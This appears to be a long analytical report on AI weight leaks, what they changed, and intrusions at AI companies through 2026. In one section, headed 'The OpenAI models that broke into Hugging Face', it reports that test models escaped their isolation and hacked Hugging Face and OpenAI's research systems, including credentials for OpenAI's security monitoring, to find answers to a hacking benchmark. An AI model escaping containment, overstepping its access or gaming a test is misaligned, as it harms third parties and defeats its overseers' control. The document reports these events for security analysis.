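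OpenAI accidentally exposed details of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Users spotted the model pages on Hugging Face before the company deleted them, and TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* described a configuration file that someone had saved. The file showed that the larger model had 128 "experts", or specialised sub-networks, and used four at a time. There is no sign that the weights spread before the release. OpenAI later joked about the leak on its release page, with a sample prompt that mentions leaked details about the model and asks it to work out how many experts it has.

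### Weights on the user's own machine

Some companies put the weights on customers' devices because a small model that runs locally is cheap, quick and private. Google's Chrome browser, for example, downloads the Gemini Nano model to the user's computer and updates it in the background, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome*. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* reports that the software that runs such models reaches hundreds of millions of devices.

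Around June 2024, a Hugging Face user called wave-on-discord posted a copy of Gemini Nano's weights from the Chrome browser, under the title *gemini nano extracted from chrome*. The main file was 1.78 gigabytes, according to the file list uploaded with it, and anyone could load it with Google's MediaPipe toolkit. The user first thought it was a raw model that would not make much sense, then found that Google had trained it to follow instructions.

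This was a leak only in a weak sense, because Google had already sent the file to everyone with the right version of Chrome, and somebody found it and copied it. A developer can encrypt such a file, but the device has to decrypt it to run the model, so a determined owner can usually extract it. The sensible policy is to put on devices only models whose release the developer could accept. This model was under two gigabytes and far behind the frontier.

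The chipmaker AMD accidentally released the AI models behind FSR 4, its software for making video games look sharper. A game using FSR 4 draws each frame at low resolution, and a neural network fills in the detail. AMD offered the software only for its newest graphics cards. On 20 August 2025, it published code to help game developers add FSR 4 to their products and mistakenly included the code for the upscaler itself. HotHardware's *AMD Responds To Accidental FSR 4 Source Code Leak* found that the release also contained the models, in an unannounced version that used a number format older cards could handle.

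AMD confirmed the error and took the files down, but users had already copied them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's already taken down mistakenly released FSR 4 source code* (2025). The files came with the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the material. In HotHardware's view, people who had downloaded them in time could argue that they still had those rights, so AMD may have had no legal way to stop them using the copies.

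Within about a month, users had converted the leaked files into a form they could add to a game. TechSpot tested it on older cards and found that at high resolution the picture was very close to the official version's, though games slowed down more. AMD later announced official support for those cards, starting in July 2026 with the more recent ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD makes FSR 4 upscaling official*. Before AMD had finished that rollout, its partner Valve, which runs the Steam games store, put an unreleased version, FSR 4.1.1, into a public test build of its own software. Valve quickly removed it, but Wccftech's *Accidentally Leaked FSR 4.1.1 INT8 Reportedly Works With RDNA 3.5 Graphics* reported that one user had downloaded it first.

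The weights in the AMD cases sharpen video games and are harmless. But the leaks required no thief or disloyal employee, only someone uploading the wrong folder, and a company with far more dangerous weights could make the same mistake. The size of a frontier model gives some protection, since someone is unlikely to attach a terabyte of data to a software update by accident.

### "Leaks" that did not involve weights

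Several incidents in 2026 were called leaks, although no weights are known to have got out. In March, a packaging error led Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code runs on top of the model and does not contain it. A hacker who broke into the music generator Suno exposed source code and customer data, according to the OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026), which does not mention weights.

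In April, Fortune (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as leaked after a group gained access to it, apparently through an outside vendor's systems. The group used the model without authorisation, but the weights did not leak. Anthropic had restricted the model to 40 companies because of its hacking ability. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that he was not surprised, and that he thought thousands of people inside those companies probably had access. If the companies had held the weights, as Mistral's customers did, Anthropic could not have shut the group out by closing an account.

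### A gated model that has held

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind at first let outsiders use it only through a website. Scientists complained that they could not check or build on the work. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* reported that the company then published the code and offered academics the weights on request.

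The arrangement looks a lot like Meta's for LLaMA. Applicants fill in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, wait two or three working days, and receive a full copy for non-commercial use if Google approves. The terms allow people to use the weights only if they got them directly from Google. Universities take this seriously. Boston University tells everyone who uses the model on its shared computers to request and download a personal copy, and Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* page explains that the university supplies the software and reference data but not the weights. (These rules multiply the number of copies, but each copy has a named person responsible for it.)

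Yet there has been no known public leak in the two years since academics got access, while LLaMA leaked after about a week. Better vetting may have helped, but a more convincing reason is that few people have any use for a stolen copy. Academics can get the weights legally for free, and others can use the free website for non-commercial work. That mainly leaves companies, and a drug company would be foolish to build a product on files it had no right to use. LLaMA appealed to a crowd of hobbyists who wanted their own chatbot and had no other way to get one, and no comparable group wants to predict protein structures.

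AlphaFold 3 may also have leaked privately. If a researcher gave the file to a colleague, neither would have any reason to announce it. Google's form may have prevented a public release but not every unauthorised copy. That would still be a useful result for a developer mainly worried about the general public.

### The cases compared

The table includes LLaMA and, for contrast, AlphaFold 3. Image generators, graphics software and protein models can't be measured on the same scale as chatbots, so the comparison with the frontier is rough.

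| Model | Date | Who held copies | Route | Distance from the frontier | Public release already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Approved researchers | Reported leak to 4chan; source unknown | Similar in kind to OpenAI's DALL-E | Yes, about five days later |
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | The developer | Break-in at its code repositories | A small firm's adaptation of an open model | No |
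| LLaMA | March 2023 | About 4,000 approved researchers | Torrent made with an applicant's download link | Close to the best models with published scores; GPT-4 overtook it within weeks | No |
| SDXL 0.9 | By 7 July 2023 | Approved researchers, testers | Torrents; source unknown | Stability AI's most advanced image model | Yes, within weeks |
| Miqu | January 2024 | A few early-access customers | A customer's employee | About 12 points behind GPT-4 on MMLU | No |
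| Gemini Nano | About June 2024 | Owners of devices running Chrome | A user copied it from the browser | Far behind, by design | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Meta; other holders unclear | Apparently an accidental exposure on Hugging Face | At the frontier: second of 67 models | Yes, almost immediately |
| FSR 4 for older cards | August 2025 | AMD | AMD published it by mistake | Not comparable | None announced |
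| FSR 4.1.1 | 2026 | AMD and Valve | Valve published it by mistake | Not comparable | Yes, as part of AMD's product |
| AlphaFold 3 | Available to academics since November 2024 | Approved academics | No known leak | A leading model in its field | No, academics only |

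## What did the leaks change in practice?

The simplest measure of what a leak changed is the number of months before someone openly published a model that performed as well. For LLaMA, that gap was between two and four and a half months, depending on which of its four sizes is compared. For Miqu, it was probably zero. NovelAI's image model has no test score to compare, so its gap can't be measured.

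### How many months each leak gained

The usual benchmark is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) used it to compare open models over time because developers have reported scores on it for years. But Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) warned that scores from different sources are hard to compare, and Falcon 40B shows how misleading such comparisons can be.

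The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon's weights on 25 May 2023, according to Gulf Business. Six days later, in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), the institute claimed that the model outperformed LLaMA and pointed to its first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard. People had noticed, though, that LLaMA's scores on that leaderboard were far below those in Meta's paper. For *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face put the same questions to the models with three different programs:

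- The original test code looks only at the letters A, B, C and D and takes whichever the model finds most probable.
- Stanford's program checks the text that the model would actually write.
- The leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of the full answers, wording included.

Falcon scored 52.7% on the leaderboard's evaluation program, against 48.8% for the largest LLaMA. It scored lower than LLaMA on the other two programs, including the original code, where it got 55.8% against LLaMA's 63.6%.

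In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, Falcon and a third family, MPT, with the same software. They worked for Meta, but for the two rival families they used the higher of their own score and any published one, and their MMLU score for Falcon is within half a point of Hugging Face's. Falcon 40B trailed both LLaMA 65B and LLaMA 33B in all eight groups of tests. So Christopher Manning, who had called Falcon the better model, was probably wrong about the larger LLaMAs, and without the leak the public would have waited until Llama 2 came out in July for a model as good.

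| Leaked model | Score | First open model to match it | That model's score | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Best on 6 of 12 tasks | MPT-7B, 5 May 2023 | Best on the other 6 | 2 months |
| LLaMA 13B | 46.9% on MMLU | Falcon 40B, 25 May 2023 | 55.4% | Just under 3 months |
| LLaMA 33B | 57.8% on MMLU | Llama 2 70B, 18 July 2023 | 68.9% | 4.5 months |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.4% on MMLU | Llama 2 70B, 18 July 2023 | 68.9% | 4.5 months |
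| Miqu | 74% to 75.5% on MMLU | Yi-34B, November 2023 | 76.3% | None |
| NovelAI's image model | No common benchmark | Unknown | – | Unknown |

The figures for the two smaller LLaMAs are debatable. MPT-7B tied with LLaMA 7B on its own developer's tests but scored only 26.8% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, compared with LLaMA 7B's 35.1%. Falcon 40B is three times the size of LLaMA 13B, so it couldn't replace it for someone using a laptop. Here too, people had to wait for Llama 2 to get a model that was as good and as small.

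The smaller models presumably offered something that MMLU didn't measure, since hobbyists got excited about LLaMA even though they had been free to use Google's Flan-T5 for months. In their paper on the first LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues listed an MMLU score of 55.1% for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model whose weights Google had published the previous autumn. One could argue from this score that the smaller models gained the public nothing, but Google had trained Flan-T5 to follow instructions on a large collection of tasks, which helps on exams. (When Meta briefly gave its 65B model similar training, its score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%.)

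Llama 2 is also a flawed yardstick, because if the leak helped persuade Meta to publish it, then without the leak it might have come later or not at all. Even so, Falcon 180B came out in September 2023 and scored 70.6%, so the gain from the leak would have been about six months.

Rivals could catch up this fast because a model of LLaMA's class was not very expensive to make. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* put the cost of training that model at about $200,000, for nine and a half days on 440 chips. MosaicML, the start-up that developed it, took some of the training data from RedPajama, another company's attempt to replicate LLaMA's training data, which Meta had described in its paper. Competitors therefore relied on some information that Meta had published on purpose, and securing the weights would not have kept it from them.

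Miqu had less of a lead over models whose weights were already public. Smol AI reported an MMLU score of 74%, and PromptLayer's *miqu-1-70b-sf* gives 75.49% for a version that users had converted back to 16 bits. In November 2023, two months before the leak, the Chinese companies 01.AI and Alibaba had published the weights of Yi-34B and Qwen-72B, for which they reported scores of 76.3% and 77.4%. By that measure the leak gained users no time, but this may slightly understate its value, because Miqu's fans mostly praised its conversation and its grasp of instructions, which MMLU doesn't test. A reasonable upper limit for the gain would be just under three months, the time until Meta published Llama 3 70B in April 2024, which scored 79.5%, or 82% after instruction training.

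When NovelAI's model was stolen, Stable Diffusion, the model it came from, had been public for six weeks, and hobbyists were already training their own anime versions, such as Waifu Diffusion. The theft gave people a professional version, which many users thought was much better. That judgment is a matter of taste, so it can't be used to estimate how many months the theft saved hobbyists.

### What people built with LLaMA

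On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an Apple laptop. It quantised the model's weights to four bits, which cut the 7B model to 4 gigabytes and the 13B model to just under 8 (Willison, 2023, *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*). Willison had the 7B model running on his laptop that night and the 13B model the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own machine.

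By 13 March, others had the 7B model running on a Pixel 6 phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a bare computer the size of a credit card. Both were too slow for practical use. The Raspberry Pi took about ten seconds per token and the phone 26, so a hundred-word answer would have taken over 20 minutes on the Pi and almost an hour on the phone. But the laptop version was usable, and Willison later wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's influence on people who run models at home. They kept using llama.cpp with other open-weight models long after they had lost interest in LLaMA.

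On 13 March, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B further trained to follow instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how they made it for under $600. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, and used these to prompt text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA on the generated examples for three hours on eight chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

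That result made people think that anyone could build a ChatGPT for $600. It deserves some scepticism, since Alpaca's authors judged the results themselves and tested only single questions, not conversations. More importantly, the $600 leaves out the cost of training LLaMA. Meta used 82,432 chip-hours to train the 7B model, which at $2 an hour comes to about $165,000. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's authors, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that he thought much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA. The rest came from distilling OpenAI's model.

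LLaMA was the most popular starting point for open models in spring 2023, but open development was already under way without it. Cerebras and Stability AI had trained their own models from scratch, and Dolly's developers had started from models by EleutherAI, a non-profit group. Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* therefore gives the leak too much credit when it lists Alpaca, Cerebras-GPT, Dolly, HuggingChat and StableLM as recent open models and describes most of them as built on LLaMA.

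### Which of this needed a leak?

Alpaca almost certainly did not depend on the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights. Meta had meant the weights to reach university researchers like the Stanford team, who kept to the licence. But the leak let more people repeat their work, because Stanford had published its data and training recipe. Anyone with the leaked weights and $100 could make their own Alpaca.

Llama.cpp could also have been written without the leak. The program contains no weights, and one programmer could write it with one copy of LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved applicants. Gerganov, who wrote it, had already written a similar program for Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI had published openly. Without the leak, he would presumably have done the same for the next good open language model, MPT-7B, which came out two months later. But his users needed the leak, because Meta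 did not (at least officially) give copies to people who just wanted a chatbot on their laptop. The excitement of that March depended on thousands of them trying it at once.

The projects that clearly needed a leak are those based on models that ordinary developers could not legally get. One example is Senku, which a user trained from Miqu. The user published the changes separately under a licence that lets anyone use them, but acknowledged on the page *Senku 70B Full exl2 3.5bpw* that the full file included the leaked model.

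The image models descended from NovelAI's are another example, because Anlatan had not offered the weights to anyone. Most of them were made by blending models. NovelAI's model and the hobbyists' anime models all came from Stable Diffusion, so their weights correspond one to one, and a user can combine two models in minutes, without any training, by averaging each pair of weights. Users widely believed that Anything V3, a popular anime model of late 2022, contained NovelAI's weights. The evidence is mostly users' claims and the similarity of the pictures, and after a few rounds of blending it is very difficult to tell what went into a model. Anlatan could send notices about a file named after its product, but it would have struggled to prove that a fifth-generation blend was partly its property.

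### The flood of spam that people expected

Many people expected the LLaMA leak to do obvious harm. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher whom gHacks quoted in *Brace for impact*, wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Willison's list of likely abuses included automated romance scams and automated radicalisation, which worried him most. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had a less specific worry. In a newsletter that CyberScoop quoted, he argued that nobody knew everything such models could do, so each one in circulation was another chance for somebody to find a dangerous ability.

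Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed within days, in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. They pointed out that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years, and that apart from one research study they could find no documented case of malicious use. They thought this was because lies and spam were already easy to write. The hard part for a spammer is finding the few people who will fall for the message, and a language model doesn't obviously help with that. They also suggested that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after a few months.

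Three months later, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had reason to list the worst cases they could find. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), gives two examples for LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate chats on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down Alpaca's public demonstration after it gave false and troubling answers. The more serious examples involved other models. They were pornographic fakes of real people made with Stable Diffusion, which its developer had published deliberately, and malware, phishing and fraud involving ChatGPT, which was closed. The senators also noted that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This was a fair point about safeguards, but it did not show that anyone had sent such a message.

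There was at least one other case, in which a software engineer, Alfredo Ortega, turned LLaMA 13B into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and users got it to produce hate speech. But according to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so this abuse didn't require the leak.

No published investigation appears to have traced a major spam, phishing or disinformation campaign to the leaked copies of LLaMA or Miqu. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right, by the test they proposed, to doubt that a flood of such misuse would follow.

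### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

It is less clear that they were right about smaller harms. When someone misuses ChatGPT, OpenAI has an account, a payment and a record of the conversation, but nobody has any of these when someone runs LLaMA at home. Known misuse is therefore bound to lean towards closed models, whose developers can look for it. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted companies that host models to publish audits of how people abuse them. This is a good idea, but the audits would not cover models that criminals run on their own computers.

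An investigator who suspects that a machine wrote a phishing email can't easily tell from the text whether it came from the leaked LLaMA, Llama 2 or a closed model. Taori and colleagues at Stanford put a statistical watermark in the output of their Alpaca demonstration so that others could recognise it, but they admitted that people could get around this once they had the weights. After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, criminals had little reason to prefer the leaked model.

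Matt Salganik, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapoor, raised a version of this problem with them. Biologists who count wild animals adjust their counts upwards for species that are harder to spot. He suggested that malicious use might also be undercounted, because it is harder to spot than students cheating on essays. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was possible but implausible, because software that detects machine-written text makes many mistakes on single messages but does fairly well on large numbers of them, and anyone who worked hard to evade it might as well write the text by hand.

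That answer works for mass spam, but much less well for a hundred carefully written emails to one company's accounts department, which would never show up in an aggregate. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence that the leak did not cause a large increase in spam, but poor evidence about whether it helped a few hundred fraudsters.

### LLaMA could not do very much

The better reason to be careful with this record is that LLaMA was a weak model. The largest version solved 23.7% of the short programming exercises in HumanEval, a standard test, on its first try, and 10.6% of the secondary-school mathematics problems in MATH. A model like that could write a plausible email but could not plan and carry out a break-in, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that plausible emails were already easy to come by.

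Models that anyone can download are now far more capable. One example is Muse Glimmer, which Meta published under a permissive licence (Willison, September 2026). It has 30 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the second-largest LLaMA, and Meta designed it to complete whole tasks as an agent. The strongest closed models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, are more capable still.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning does not automatically apply to models that can find unknown flaws in software. It depended on text already being cheap to produce, and they accepted that malware written with open models would count against openness if criminals began using it in real attacks. They doubted that criminals lacked technical expertise. That was reasonable when the help available was LLaMA's, but a model that can find unknown flaws would give most criminals an ability they do not have. If such a model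 leaked four and a half months before the public would otherwise have had access to an equivalent, defenders would have to find and fix those flaws while attackers were already using the model.

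## What have intruders taken from AI companies, and did they reach the weights?

There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model. Intruders and disloyal employees have taken many other things from AI companies, including chip designs, source code and passwords. One group used a restricted Anthropic model for two weeks without permission. The closest case to weight theft since the NovelAI break-in was in October 2026, when criminals got access to some customers' unfinished models at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other businesses.

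### Designs and know-how

In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had told its employees and board in April 2023, but not the public. Its executives assumed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to The Blaze, which summarised the newspaper's report. They did not treat the break-in as a national security risk or inform the FBI.

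Their assumption may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check it at the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in spring 2024, said that its security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. The firing, which he said was for political reasons, gave him a grievance, and OpenAI disputed his description of its security. The break-in gives his claim only limited support, because a forum that employees use every day is bound to be easier to get into than a well-guarded store of weights.

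The forum's contents may still have been valuable to a competitor, because knowing which ideas worked can spare it many expensive experiments.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took designs for the computers that train and run models. Over about a year starting in May 2022, he copied to a personal account thousands of pages of confidential documents about Google's AI chips, the machines built around them, and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He also had secret ties to two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Google found out in December 2023, and federal agents arrested him in March 2024. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

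According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google took about a year and a half to notice. That is alarming for a company with its resources, but the method only works for documents, because terabytes of weights can't be pasted into a notes application. The trade secrets in the case did not include any weights, so the case is weak evidence of how well Google guards its models.

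AI companies also share know-how with contractors such as Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train models. Hackers who broke into Mercor obtained information about Anthropic's past practices, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on an earlier Bloomberg story. The article does not mention weights, and a company that supplies training material has no obvious need for them. But the information later helped a different group find Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

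### Source code

A group that the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into Microsoft through an old test account in late November 2023. The hackers read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft noticed on 12 January 2024 and disclosed the break-in a week later, saying it had no evidence that the hackers had reached any source code or AI systems. In March, it reported that the hackers had since used information from the emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

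Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, so it has copies of some very valuable weights. In March, the company also said it had found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts, which should include that service. The hackers do not seem to have been looking for weights, since Microsoft's investigation found that they had started by searching for what the company knew about them.

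Anthropic's source code leaked without a break-in in March 2026, when the company accidentally published the code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The OECD notes that the release also exposed some of the company's internal plans. Anthropic made a similar mistake with its Mythos model. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that his magazine, Fortune, learned of the model because Anthropic had left details of it in a database that anyone could open.

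Neither mistake exposed any weights, but both are a little worrying because they happened at a company that was about to announce a model it considered too dangerous to release.

The break-in at Suno also exposed source code but is not known to have exposed any weights. It mainly embarrassed the company by drawing attention to its collection of copyrighted music.

### Two weeks with Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic therefore gave access only to launch partners, such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to around 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

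A handful of people in a private Discord channel were using the model on the same day. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the channel was for people who collect information about unreleased AI models. One of them appears to have worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used the information from Mercor to guess the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones.

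Bloomberg first reported the access on 21 April, after the group showed it screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor or affected its core systems.

Nothing suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could stop the group from using Mythos by cutting off its access, but it had to notice the use first. When Bloomberg's report appeared, the group had been using Mythos for two weeks and still had access. Anthropic's monitoring of users either failed or did not extend to the vendor.

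Cutting off access doesn't take back what intruders have already got from a model, either. The group said it was only curious, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it had not used Mythos for attacks. But a criminal gang could have spent the same two weeks collecting flaws and attack code. Both would have remained usable after Anthropic cut off access, until somebody fixed each flaw. If a model is dangerous mainly because of the flaws it can find, a short period of unauthorised use could do some of the same damage as a stolen copy.

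David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune that if a random online forum had got in, then China already had too. He was guessing, and the forum was better placed than "random" suggests, because it had a contractor among its members and information from an earlier breach. But an intelligence service can also recruit a contractor, and it would not have demonstrated its access to Bloomberg, as the forum did.

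Criminals also steal access to ordinary models, on a much larger scale. In an attack called LLMjacking, they steal the credentials of a business that pays for an AI model and resell the access, leaving the business with the bill. Security researchers at Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and found that some organisations had lost as much as $1 million before they shut the thieves out (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

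At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, $100,000 buys ten billion tokens, or roughly eight billion words, which is far more than most fraudsters could use. Someone who only wants to use a good model for a few weeks can do it through a hijacked account, without stealing a terabyte of weights or paying for the hardware to run them. But the developer's safeguards still apply, so a hijacked account is much less useful to someone who wants help the model would refuse to give.

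### The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

In the most serious of the 2026 intrusions, the intruders were OpenAI's own models. In July, the company was testing how well several of them could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. It had tried to cut them off from the internet, but they reached it anyway, broke into Hugging Face and took control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

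Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. On 16 July, it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI explained that the second was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

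OpenAI revealed the full extent of the breach in a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, gained complete control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data.

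Hugging Face, which stores a huge number of models, said in July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. An intruder who could alter those models could have given people who download them a harmful version. The company's finding doesn't show whether the intruders stole any models, because public models are free to download and the ones worth stealing are those that customers keep private on the site.

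Elastic, a security software company, wrote that the only customer content Hugging Face later found the intruders had accessed was the solutions to two hacking tests, in five datasets. If that finding is complete, the intruders did not open any customer's private model.

The intruders got further inside OpenAI. Axios reported that they gained administrator access to a research cluster and to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, and that they could read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the tool OpenAI used to monitor its own security. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the events had not affected customer data or how its products worked.

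In its account of the incident, OpenAI does not list weights among the things the models reached. It describes the cluster as one that supported virtual machines, the simulated computers on which models carry out their tasks, and such a cluster would not need to hold a frontier model's weights. But stolen secrets can give access to other systems, and an intruder with 956 of them has many places to try. After the incident, OpenAI announced that it would further restrict access to weights. That could mean the models had come close to reaching them, or just that the company was tightening all its security at once.

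OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the hacking, and barred its own researchers from using it. These measures contain the model only if nobody else has a copy.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the models on 27 June, two weeks before they entered Hugging Face, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In its July statement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity, but according to the timeline in its August post, the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had told the public. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

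None of this shows that OpenAI's weights were out of reach. The models were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym and went to Hugging Face because they guessed it might have them. Nearly all the tasks they discussed with each other during the intrusion were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. An intruder with the same access but a different goal might have looked for weights instead.

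The investigation also showed that AI models' safety filters can hinder the victim of an attack without stopping the attacker. Hugging Face wanted a model to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It first tried leading closed models, but their filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. It finished in hours what it said would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside its systems. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, and OpenAI has since given it access to models with fewer restrictions on security work.

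### Unfinished models at Fireworks

Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers on its own and rented machines. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. In a second intrusion, on 23 and 24 October, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines and reached those machines from there.

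Fireworks published its first notice three days after discovering the first breach. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the company had then confirmed access only to secrets and had seen no sign that account or model data had leaked. On 9 November, Fireworks published a much longer list of what the attackers had reached. For a limited set of accounts, it included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. 杨's summary of the notice describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

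This is the only one of the 2026 cases in which a company has acknowledged that intruders reached weights. It is hard to judge how much they got, because "incomplete" could mean that training had not finished or that parts of the files were missing. The reports do not identify the customers or make clear whether the attackers copied the weights or only had access to them. Bloomberg links the models' exposure to the first of the two breaches, while 杨 gives one list for both.

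The models were probably not at the frontier. Businesses use Fireworks largely to run and adapt open-weight models, so the unfinished weights were most likely customised versions of models that anyone can download. If so, a thief would gain little beyond the customer's improvements, much as NovelAI's intruder did. The theft could hurt a company that had spent months on those improvements, but it would not give anyone a new dangerous capability.

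The attackers may not have cared about the weights. Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group that was after money, and described the attacks as part of the recent wave of LLMjacking. Such groups want credentials they can resell, and a half-trained model for sorting customer complaints has no obvious buyer.

### How often a vendor was the way in

In three of the nine cases described here, a vendor was the way in or the victim: Mercor, Mythos and Fireworks, all in 2026. At Google the weak point was an employee, and at Microsoft it was an old test account. Anthropic published the code of Claude Code through a packaging mistake. Nine publicly known cases are too few to estimate what share of incidents involve vendors.

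The count understates the problem, though, because a break-in at one vendor can spread to many companies. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, traced incidents at three businesses back to Fireworks:

- At Uber, an attacker used credentials that belonged to Fireworks to read data from drivers' licences. Uber's alerts never went off.
- At Cursor, which makes a programming tool, a key that the company had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, and somebody used them to plant a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code.
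- At Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, the exposed data included customers' conversations with its AI assistant.

Notion first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, almost four weeks after Fireworks discovered the first breach, according to Greig. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed data belonging to Notion's customers. The second breach came through one of Fireworks' vendors, so a Notion user's data could be at risk because of a cloud company that neither the user nor Notion had dealt with.

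A breach at a vendor can expose weights only if the vendor has them. Fireworks needed to have its customers' models to run and train them. The vendor in the Mythos case seems to have been able only to send requests to the model, which limited the damage. A frontier developer can withhold its weights from most of its suppliers, but if it rents computers to run its models, the weights have to be on those computers. The large cloud companies are therefore the suppliers that matter most. They have far better security than a start-up, but the Russian hackers were in Microsoft's email for about seven weeks before Microsoft noticed.

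### Why frontier weights are missing from the list

The table groups the cases by what the intruders reached, or what the company exposed by accident. It includes NovelAI for comparison.

| Asset | Where outsiders or insiders got it | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a frontier model | No known case | Very little |
| Other weights | NovelAI; customers' unfinished models at Fireworks (access confirmed, copying unclear) | Very little |
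| Designs and know-how | OpenAI's forum; Google, through Ding; Mercor | Prosecute or sue, but people can't unlearn what they have read |
| Source code | Microsoft; Suno; Hugging Face; Claude Code, by accident | Fix any flaws that the code reveals |
| Credentials | Microsoft; Hugging Face; OpenAI's research systems; Fireworks | Replace them |
| Use of a model | Claude Mythos Preview; hijacked business accounts | Cut off access |

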